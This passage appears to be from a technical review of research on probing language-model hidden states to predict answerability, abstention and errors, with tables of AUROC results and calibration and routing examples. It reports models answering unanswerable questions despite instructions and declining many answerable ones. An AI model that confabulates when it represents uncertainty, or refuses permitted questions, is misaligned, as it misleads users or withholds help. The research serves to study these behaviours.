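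False premises are harder to detect. *Two Axes* used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Because all the questions come from the same forum, counting words gave an AUROC of only 0.59. Probes on five models scored 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware. The probes do pick up a real signal, but most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware seems specific to that dataset.

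### Answering anyway

A model may carry information about answerability without acting on it. The hint worked well for the models of 2023, but newer models still fail when given similar instructions. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on math problems that lacked necessary information. One problem used an operation that it never defined. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable problems, but the five models did so only 17 to 54% of the time.

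By the end of the models' reasoning, linear probes could usually separate solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. For one of the models, which declined only 21% of the unsolvable problems, Kamiński and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 0.87 from the prompt alone. The title of Liu and colleagues' paper is too strong, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Still, the hidden states distinguish unsolvable problems much better than the replies do.

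More capable models aren't automatically better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no improvement in abstention between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models they compared with their original versions.

A 2026 forum post describes a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its author ran all 3,369 SelfAware questions through the model and trained probes at the last prompt token. By layer 15 of 32, a probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group). But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, and a probe for correct abstention never exceeded 74.1%. The unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further in the unanswerable direction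 than the ones it declined.

This is an informal experiment on one small model, and the 97.4% is weak evidence of an abstract sense of answerability because word counts also do well on the same dataset. The model declined 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27%), slightly more than its rate on the unanswerable ones, so its refusals didn't track answerability. Many of the answerable questions are trivia, and the model may have declined them because it didn't know the answers.

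The abstention labels are also questionable. A 3-billion-parameter model assigned them, and the author checked only 15. A reply that sets out both views on whether people invented mathematics isn't a confabulation, even if the labeling model counts it as an answer.

The post includes no intervention on the hidden states, but Lavi and colleagues added and subtracted their direction in two other models. Adding enough of it made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions but also on 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19% and 2%, respectively. The direction therefore controls whether the models decline to answer, even when the passage contains the answer. This isn't surprising, because Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable".

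### Warnings before the first token

In Ashok and May's abstention experiment, the model writes out its reasoning about each question before it answers or declines. Ashok and May set the confidence threshold for their probe's early predictions using ideas from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use validation data to limit errors on new data of the same kind.

They chose the lowest cutoff q on the probe's probability for which, on the validation questions,

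(correct predictions with probability ≥ q) / (all predictions with probability ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

Suppose 200 validation predictions reach a probability of 0.7 and 170 of them are correct. The ratio is 0.85, so a cutoff of 0.7 is too low. If 120 predictions reach 0.8 and 109 are correct, the ratio is 0.91 and a cutoff of 0.8 qualifies. If no cutoff qualifies, the system makes no early predictions and the model answers as usual.

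The error rate of under 10% on abstention covers both predictions that the model will answer and predictions that it will decline, so it isn't the false-alarm rate of the warnings alone.

Ashok and May's rule doesn't guarantee the 90% level, though they describe it as provable. The standard theorem limits errors over all questions, while their rule picks a cutoff based on the accuracy of the predictions that pass it. In another experiment, where probes predicted whether the model would follow a required JSON format, accuracy fell as low as 84% on one dataset, and no predictions passed the cutoff on another. When the probes had to predict whether the model would be unsure of its answer, they made predictions for only about 4% of questions. They also did slightly worse when the model's output was long.

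*Two Axes* uses a stricter procedure, which chooses the cutoff on one part of the data and calculates an upper limit on the error rate from a separate part. On CREPE, the target was to answer no more than 15% of the questions with false premises. Four of the five models met this target, but they answered only 9 to 25% of the questions with sound premises.

A simple instruction may work better than a probe. When Kamiński and colleagues made four models abstain whenever a probe fired, the share of questions handled correctly rose by 15 to 21 percentage points. Adding one line to the prompt about when to abstain raised it by 5 to 9 points more than the probe did.

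### Three states to keep apart

It is easy to confuse a question that has no answer with one the model doesn't know the answer to or is about to decline. These cases call for different responses. If a question can't be answered because it leaves out a dog's weight, the system should ask for the weight. If the model lacks a fact, the fact may be easy to look up. If the model is about to decline, the system may not need to do either.

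*Two Axes* found that a probe can distinguish the first two states. For each of five models, the experiment trained a probe to separate unanswerable SelfAware questions from those the model answered correctly, leaving out the answerable questions it got wrong. The probe then separated these omitted questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but from the correctly answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. Both groups of answerable questions come from the same sources, so similar wording probably explains part of why the probe scored them alike. Even so, a probe that detects unanswerable questions very well can miss most of a model's ordinary factual errors.

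Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found a similar limit without using SelfAware. They trained a probe on Gemma 2 to detect whether a passage answers a question, and it was about 90% accurate on SQuAD. It did poorly when the passage only mentioned a person and the question asked whether the model knew that person's age. The question counted as answerable for Gerard Butler, whose name the model could be expected to recognize, and unanswerable for the unfamiliar Tania Scott, although neither passage gave an age.

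## Predicting correctness from the question alone

A model can answer a question incorrectly even when it recognizes the entity and the question is answerable. Researchers have tried to predict such errors from the question alone since at least 2022.

### P(IK) and the first query probes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly when sampling at temperature 1, or one minus the error risk. They studied Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. For each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model and trained it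 to predict the label at the question's last token.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the new output, so their method was not a probe in the strict sense. Their results are good evidence of what a model can learn to predict about its own answers, but weaker evidence of what its hidden states contained before that training.

The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model. Neither version trained on GSM8K, the set of math word problems in the last row.

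| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The scores were well calibrated on trivia but usually too low on new tasks. On the story passages, the version trained only on trivia gave low scores to almost everything.

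P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions had no supporting text. It was 18% for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On math problems, longer hints generally raised P(IK), while hints written for a different problem lowered it.

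A high P(IK), the probability that "I know," does not necessarily mean that a model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with a counterexample, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that doesn't know what a composite number is could guess at random and be right about 75% of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75. The score may also reflect how hard a question is for any model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, they found that only a small part of the score was specific to each.

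In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small nonlinear network on the hidden state of the query's last token in Llama 2 7B, leaving the model itself unchanged. They tested the network on 15 types of task, including translation, summarization and dialogue. It predicted whether the response would be a hallucination with an average accuracy of 84.32%, including 74.2% on dialogue, 76.9% on translation and 96% on converting numbers. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was of little use because it nearly always answered yes. The network's prediction took 0.05 seconds per query, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate a response of up to 50 tokens.

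The labels make the 84% hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues combined three automatic measures, which compared the response's wording with a reference answer, checked whether one followed logically from the other, and tested the response's faithfulness by generating questions about it. They labeled a response only when all three measures agreed, which removed many borderline cases. Two of the measures used the median score as the cutoff, so a response could count as an error because it scored worse than the median, even if it wasn't false.

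The network didn't learn a general way to predict errors either. After training on question answering, it was 73% accurate on new question-answering datasets but 65% accurate on translation. After training on translation, it was only 37.5% accurate on question answering.

### A correctness direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a much simpler predictor would transfer better. For six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed the difference between the average hidden state before right answers to trivia questions and the average before wrong ones. They then used this difference, without retraining, to predict correctness on GSM8K math problems and on questions about birth years, which countries cities are in, Olympic medals and simple arithmetic.

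Their main question-only baseline was a logistic regression on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's wording. It was trained on the same right and wrong labels as the direction but did not use the answering model's hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text embeddings |
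|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, logistic regression on the text embeddings predicted correctness better than the direction for five of the six models, and a more flexible predictor built from decision trees on the same embeddings did so for all six. Hidden states may therefore be unnecessary for predicting errors on a single familiar kind of question. On new kinds of question, excluding GSM8K, the direction beat the logistic regression in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The text predictor presumably learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, which would not help it predict errors about birth years. The result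 is good evidence that the direction is less tied to topic than the text predictor, though a direction that tracks general difficulty might transfer in the same way.

The direction failed on GSM8K but predicted correctness well on simple sums, so it didn't fail on all questions involving numbers. Even at the best layer for GSM8K, its AUROC didn't exceed 0.68 for any model. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did somewhat better than chance, with accuracies of 65 to 67%.

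In every model, the direction predicted correctness poorly in the early layers, and its performance leveled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 44 of 64 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3.3 70B it was layer 76 of 80, though the signal had appeared earlier and performance had already leveled off by then.

The direction worked reasonably well when learned from only 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540. But directions learned from narrower training sets were less reliable. Those learned separately from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some had picked up features specific to one kind of question.

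Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The hidden states before these replies lay further toward the "wrong" end of the direction than those before incorrect answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues concluded that the direction also reflects confidence, which they supported with plots but no correlation coefficient. They had also labeled "I don't know" as wrong during training. That would move such replies toward the "wrong" end, but it wouldn't by itself put them beyond incorrect answers.

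Scores on individual questions also fit the idea that the score reflects confidence. Among the questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The question about A. A. Milne's birth year also scored high, although the model's answer was ten years too late, and the one about the actor Jim Carter scored low even though the model got it right.

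### Latents that are active before errors

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a similar signal. In an experiment separate from their work on known-entity and unknown-entity latents, which describe the entity, they searched for latents whose activity differed before right and wrong answers. They used chat models, removed every question the model declined to answer, and read the hidden states at the tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction.

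For each latent they computed a t-statistic, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation within each group. Written so that a positive value means more activity before errors, it is

t = (m_wrong − m_right) / √(s²_wrong / n_wrong + s²_right / n_right)

where m is the latent's average activity in a group, s its standard deviation and n the number of answers. As before, they ranked latents by their worst result across entity types. They left out basketball players for the smaller model, Gemma 2B, because it declined almost every question about them.

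The best latent in Gemma 2B separated right from wrong answers in the test set with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary web text, it was most active on phrases about missing information, such as reports that the cause of a fire was under investigation or that a patient's condition was undisclosed. It also raised the probabilities of words related to the unknown. Latents in the larger Gemma 2 9B separated right from wrong answers in a similar way.

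An AUROC of 0.73 is modest, but it comes from a single latent that the autoencoder learned without correctness labels. The latent's activity on unrelated news text makes it easier to interpret than a probe's thousands of weights. In this experiment, its activity was associated with wrong answers rather than with declining to answer, so the models sometimes represented something like uncertainty and answered anyway.

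### Mathematics and code

The trivia direction may fail on GSM8K because the hidden states contain no forecast for mathematics, or because that forecast lies along another direction. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes directly on mathematics and found evidence that the forecast lies along another direction. On GSM8K, their probes had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.78 for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. A probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, still had an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K for the larger model.

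The prompts may also explain part of the earlier failure, because they probably left the models little room to write out their working. The models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested solved only 11 to 44% of the GSM8K problems, while an ordinary Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 69% in tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues.

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared each probe with two question-only baselines, one using the question's length and the other using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. On MATH, where each model's answer was the most common of five samples, the probes for the two Qwen2.5-Math models scored 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for TF-IDF and about 0.7 for length. The words alone were therefore enough for most of the ranking performance, and using the hidden states added about 0.07 to 0.08.

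The margin was smaller on programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, where a model passed if any of five attempts worked. For two small coding models, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for TF-IDF. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, TF-IDF scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 compared with 0.81.

#### Hard for people and hard for the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguished difficulty for students from difficulty for models, using about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each problem comes with a difficulty estimate based on which students solved it. They measured each model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same problems, then trained one probe to predict the difficulty for students and another to predict the model's success rate.

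The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree perfectly. By this measure, the probes for human difficulty scored 0.83 to 0.87, and those for the model's own success only 0.40 to 0.64. Hidden states thus contain a good estimate of how hard a problem is for students, even where that difficulty is a poor guide to the model's own results. The predictions of the model's success were still better than the human ratings at identifying which problems the model would fail, so the two signals differ.

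Differences in the labels partly explain the gap between the correlations. Lugoloobi and colleagues had only five attempts per problem for the largest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, so its success rate could take just six values. When the model solves most problems every time, many problems are tied at a success rate of 1, and no predictor can rank them. The students' ratings are finer-grained and probably less noisy.

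#### Longer reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers and has low, medium and high effort settings. The probes use its hidden states from before this reasoning begins, so their predictions can't reflect anything the model works out while reasoning. Averaged over three mathematics sets, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose. A small nonlinear network still reached 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues inferred that the signal was still present but harder to extract with a linear probe.

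The separate results give a different picture.

| GPT-OSS-20B at high effort | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 test problems) | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The nonlinear probe beat the linear probe only on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the model got 28 of 30 problems right. The AUROC there depended entirely on how the probe ranked the two problems the model got wrong. The linear probe did better on the two large sets. The difference between 0.64 and 0.76 is therefore very weak evidence for a nonlinear signal.

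There is better evidence that prediction gets harder with longer reasoning. On the 2,975 AMC test problems, the linear probe's score fell from 0.79 to 0.74 and then 0.69 as reasoning effort increased, but on MATH it stayed at about 0.85.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the model wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, and they argued that length follows human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failure. Their dismissal of the model's chance of failure is doubtful, because the model also succeeded less often when its reasoning was longer.

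### Better labels and more flexible probes

A plain linear probe uses one label per question and one hidden state. Three recent changes relax these limits.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev train their probe on soft targets, meaning the fraction y of sampled answers that are wrong. For a predicted risk p, training minimizes

−[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when the predicted probability p equals the fractional label y. Kadavath and colleagues had already achieved the same effect in 2022 by repeating each question, since 20 copies with one label and 10 with the other give the same average loss as a single fractional label. Miftakhova and Zaytsev added the statistical justification and the comparison with greedy labels.

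They also let the probe draw on every token of the prompt. Their attention probe learns a vector q and gives token j the weight

α(j) = exp(q · h(j)) / Σ exp(q · h(k))

where the sum runs over all tokens k in the prompt. If q · h is 2 for one token and 0 for two others, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The probe averages the hidden states with these weights and applies the usual logistic formula to the result. This could help when the telling token is a rare name in the middle of a question.

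The attention probe beat a linear probe by up to 0.23 AUROC. But that linear probe gave every token equal weight and used only the last layer, while Miftakhova and Zaytsev found the strongest signal in intermediate layers. The attention probe's advantage over a linear probe on the last prompt token at a well-chosen layer may be much smaller. The two researchers also tested soft targets only with the attention probe, so it is unclear how much a linear probe would gain from them.

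Mrykhin and Malykh's prompt embedding probes change the input instead. The method inserts a few learned vectors among the prompt's token vectors, usually about five at the beginning, and trains them together with a linear probe while the model's weights stay fixed. For hidden states with 2,560 entries, five vectors and the probe have 15,361 trainable numbers in total.

When Mrykhin and Malykh applied the method after the answer, it raised the AUROC for Qwen3-32B on trivia from 0.755 to 0.868. The method also worked before the answer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, it beat even a linear probe that had access to the finished answer. But it transferred poorly to new datasets. When they trained it on two of their three datasets and tested it on the third, its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.63, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for the linear probe.

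Training also takes a lot of compute, because every update has to pass through the whole model. It took about 85 minutes on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, and about 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The inserted vectors also alter the hidden states that the probe reads. A high score therefore shows that the model can produce a useful forecast with the right vectors inserted, but doesn't establish that the forecast is there when the model reads the question normally.

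### From a score to a decision

A position along a direction isn't yet a probability. One common conversion, which Lugoloobi and colleagues used, is Platt scaling. It fits two numbers a and b on validation questions so that

risk = 1 − σ(a · s + b)

where s is the probe's score. Suppose the rodeo question has a score of −0.8, and the validation questions gave a = 1.5 and b = 0.4. Then a · s + b is −0.8, σ(−0.8) is 0.31, and the estimated error risk is 0.69.

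What to do next depends on the losses involved. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10 units, a search as 1, and a call to a stronger model as 2. Suppose also that the answer would still be wrong 15% of the time after a search and 20% with the stronger model. The expected loss of each action is its own loss plus 10 times the remaining chance of error.

| Action | Price | Remaining risk | Expected cost |
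|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Look it up | 1 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Pass it to the stronger model | 2 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

The system should look up the answer. If the question were a competition problem with the same score, a search might leave the risk of error at 0.65 and the expected loss at 7.5, so passing the question on would be best. If the risk were 0.10, answering directly would have an expected loss of only 1.0.

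The probe can miss an error or raise a false alarm. If it misses an error, the user gets a confabulated answer with a penalty of 10, when a search would have had an average penalty of 2.5, so the miss adds 7.5. A false alarm adds 2.5, because the system searches on a question it would have answered correctly with no penalty. That 2.5 includes the chance that a bad search result turns a right answer into a wrong one. Since a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the system should search whenever the risk of error exceeds 0.25. The threshold would be much lower in medicine, and in a trivia game it might be so high that searching is never worthwhile.

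These calculations need calibrated risks, and calibration often fails on new kinds of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the direction learned from trivia ranked Ministral 8B's answers about cities with an AUROC of 0.84. But with the cutoff learned from trivia, it predicted whether those answers were correct with 50% accuracy, compared with 77% for a direction and cutoff learned from the city questions. A system that moves to new questions should at least refit the calibration parameters a and b on a sample of them.

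Routing applies the same reasoning to several models at once. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options, namely two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. For each question they chose the option with the highest value of

p(i) − λ · c(i)

where p(i) is the predicted chance that option i succeeds, c(i) is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The table shows results on the 5,000 MATH test problems, with costs based on commercial prices.

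| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| High effort for every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Medium effort for every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.20 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Perfect foresight | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matches high effort at about 70% lower cost, as Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasize, but using medium effort for everything saves 71% and loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Medium effort is the more sensible baseline, and the router at λ = 0.20 is 0.3 points more accurate and 12% cheaper than it. Most of the saving over high effort therefore comes from avoiding an expensive setting that these problems rarely need. The last row assumes that the system knows in advance which options will succeed, and its large lead shows how much routing could still improve with better predictions.

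On GSM8K, where every option was already accurate, the router matched the 94.5% accuracy of always using the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model but cost slightly more, at $0.47 instead of $0.43. On AIME 2025, it matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort for about a third less, but 30 problems are too few to show how large the saving would be on other problems of that difficulty.

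## Whether the probe reads the model or the difficulty of the question

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything about the model's own knowledge. Some questions are hard for almost everyone, and a hidden state that represents a question also represents much of what makes it hard, such as an obscure name or a long chain of steps. A probe that detects these features will predict errors on hard questions and right answers on easy ones. Someone who reads the questions carefully might make the same predictions, so a high AUROC alone isn't evidence that a model has information about itself.

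### An AUROC of 0.85 from difficulty alone

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly, but only 20 of 100 hard ones. A score that records only the group gives every easy question a 1 and every hard question a 0. The 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones make 9,900 pairs:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 90 × 80 = 7,200 | the right answer |
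| Easy | Easy | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie |
| Hard | Hard | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | tie |
| Hard | Easy | 20 × 10 = 200 | the wrong answer |

With ties counting as half, the AUROC is (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900, or about 0.85. That is higher than the 0.73 to 0.83 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got on trivia with their correctness direction. But the score does not help find the ten easy questions the model will get wrong.

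Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar figure in real data. He took 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 math problems, and scored each solution by how often the model's other solutions to the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other solution. The score still had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution's text or any hidden state. Published probes on reasoning models have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

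Bulut's score comes from R1's own record on the same problem, so it measures how hard the problem is for R1. That difficulty may not be apparent from the text, so someone who only read the problems might not match the probes.

### Difficulty for people, for models and for this model

Testing theory offers a convenient way to separate what a model shares with other models from what is peculiar to it. If p is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly, then

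log[p / (1 − p)] = a − d + e

where a is the model's general ability, d is the question's difficulty for models in general, and e is how much better or worse this model does on this question than a and d would predict. When a probe ranks questions for a single model, a is the same for all of them and has no effect. The probe's AUROC can come from d, from e or from both.

Difficulty for people overlaps with d but is a separate quantity. The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on competition problems predicted human difficulty better than they predicted a model's own success rate. TF-IDF showed the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success. The correlations from hidden states were higher than those from TF-IDF by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned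 for longer, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and the student ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The probe for the model's success could still be detecting what is hard for models in general.

Knowing that a question is hard for people, or for most models, is knowledge about the question. Only e is a candidate for self-knowledge, and even predicting e isn't enough, because an outsider may be able to do it from the model's past results. For example, anyone who has seen past results for the Polish models in the Bielik family could learn that they do unusually well on questions about Polish writers, if they do. To count as self-knowledge, a model's hidden states should predict its successes better than an outsider can with the same question and the same record of past results. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies a similar standard to models'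 reports about themselves, requiring a model to do better than another model with the same external information.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trains a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether at least one of the model's six answers to a question is correct. A high score means the model can reach a right answer, but it doesn't mean the model recognizes when its own answer is wrong.

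### What each control can exclude

Researchers use five controls against the difficulty objection. They aren't interchangeable.

| Control | What it excludes if the probe still does well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | The features of the text that the baseline can use | Difficulty that a better reader would notice |
| One difficulty group | Differences between the groups | Differences within the group |
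| Transfer without refitting | Topics and wording peculiar to the training questions | Signs of difficulty common to both datasets |
| Two answers to one question | Every difference between questions | Anything the model represents before it starts to answer |
| Another model's hidden states | Whatever the other model represents about the question | One model simply representing questions better than the other |

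Comparing two answers to the same question can't test a pre-answer signal, although it looks like the cleanest control. A model computes the same hidden state at the last prompt token each time it processes the same prompt, and its answers differ only because of the random sampling afterward. A probe at that token gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5. The comparison holds fixed how hard the question is for this particular model as well as for models in general. It can show whether a signal contains information about one attempt, but failing it isn't evidence against self-knowledge at the end of the prompt.

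### ConfabQA

Some test sets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after a model's training ended, so a probe can predict correctness simply by detecting a recent year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a test set designed to address this problem. It adds obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards, which a model probably encountered in training but is likely to get wrong. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of ConfabQA's 143 questions about well-known older facts, 33% of the 153 about obscure older facts and 20% of the 488 about recent facts.

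Kazei trained probes at the last prompt token and compared them with four question-only baselines. The first used word count, the second used simple properties of the text, the third added the question's subject area, and the fourth also added its ConfabQA category. The fourth is hard to beat because the category is already a rough label for difficulty. The result is the best probe's accuracy minus the best baseline's, in percentage points.

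For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 points over all questions and 3.0 points on the older ones. On the obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. These differences were no larger than the variation between test folds. Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines, so we would expect a margin slightly above zero even without a signal.

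The results were very different for Llama 3.2 3B on two other sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. PopQA asks about entities that vary widely in popularity. For both sets, Kazei repeatedly drew samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Target of the probe | Questions | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | PopQA | +4.4 | not measured | +24.9 |
| Correctness | TriviaQA | +9.6 | not measured | +21.3 |
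| Abstention or confabulation | ConfabQA | +7.4 | +16.3 | +2.2 |

Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model but had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Abstention doesn't explain most of it either. Llama declined 63% of the PopQA questions and Qwen 2%. The correctness labels count abstentions as failures, so Llama's probe could have done well just by predicting them. But after Kazei removed the abstentions, Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points.

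Kazei suspects that the difference comes from training. Llama 3's developers generated training examples in which the model declines to answer questions it had answered confidently but incorrectly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways. A proper test would train copies of the same base model with and without such examples.

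Llama's signal also transferred well between datasets, so its probes detect more than the topics of one dataset. Kazei trained a probe on each of the three datasets and applied it unchanged to the other two. Compared with a baseline of always guessing the more common label, Llama's probes were 18.9 points more accurate on their own dataset and 15.2 points more accurate on the others. The transferred Qwen and Gemma probes did worse on average than this baseline.

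It is less clear whether the probes detect something specific to Llama. A word-counting baseline trained on at most 800 questions can't learn which of hundreds of names are famous, because most names appear only once. A language model has that information from its own training. Llama's large margin could come partly from representing fame well, which would also help predict many other models' errors and would transfer between datasets. Kazei didn't test whether another model's hidden states predict Llama's errors equally well.

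The signal for abstention is easier to explain. All 147 of Qwen's abstentions were on recent questions, but the probe beat the baselines by 9.6 points even among recent questions alone, so it wasn't just detecting a recent date. Nearly all the abstentions opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for words, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The last hidden state determines the model's next word, so it isn't surprising that a probe can detect an upcoming "as". The signal therefore comes from the model rather than the question, but it reflects what the model is about to do, and not necessarily what it knows.

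On ConfabQA, the abstention probe's margin over the baselines for Llama was within the noise. Llama had declined 97.5% of the recent questions it didn't answer correctly, which left only 12 confabulations. On PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe for abstention beat the baselines by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

### What hidden states add to simpler predictors

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from sets of premises. A predictor with only four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every pre-answer probe when applied to a different set of problems. You can largely tell how difficult such a problem is from its structure, which makes these tasks a hard test for hidden-state probes. The tasks are less informative about factual recall, where questions about facts the model has learned can be worded the same way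 as questions about facts it hasn't.

The same experiments show that poor labels can make probes look better relative to predictors that use only visible features of the answer. When a keyword match decided whether a finished answer was correct, a probe scored 0.856, about the same as the 0.870 for a predictor based on ten visible features. When two strong language models graded the answers instead, the probe fell to between 0.82 and 0.84 for a 4-billion-parameter model, while the visible features rose to between 0.95 and 0.97. Most bad answers were fragments or incomplete conclusions, so their faults were easy to detect from the text.

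Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a predictor that already uses the question, the answer, its format, the probabilities of its tokens and its agreement with other samples. They compared the predictor's AUROC with and without a single score from a hidden-state probe. The probe used hidden states from the answer itself, so the results don't directly measure a pre-answer signal.

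Both tasks came from computer security. In one, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to recall the identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it included an identifier that didn't exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions, for which the table uses a baseline that includes the model's full response.

| Task | Model | Baseline | With hidden states | Gain |
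|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Differences in the baselines mostly explain why hidden states raise AUROC very little on recall and modestly on multiple choice. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a recall baseline of 0.989 leaves little room for improvement. The hidden states closed about 14% of the gap between the baseline and 1 on recall, and 16 to 17% on multiple choice. The recall baseline is unusually strong because the same invented identifiers could occur in both the training and test data. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98.

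On recall, Qwen's hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.944 but added only 0.002 to the baseline, so their AUROC alone is a poor guide to how much they add. Removing the token probabilities and the agreement between samples from the baseline increased the apparent contribution of the hidden states, even though the combined predictor got worse.

### Two answers to the same question

Once a model has started to answer, its hidden states can differ between attempts, and the comparison of two answers becomes useful. Bulut gives the relevant formula:

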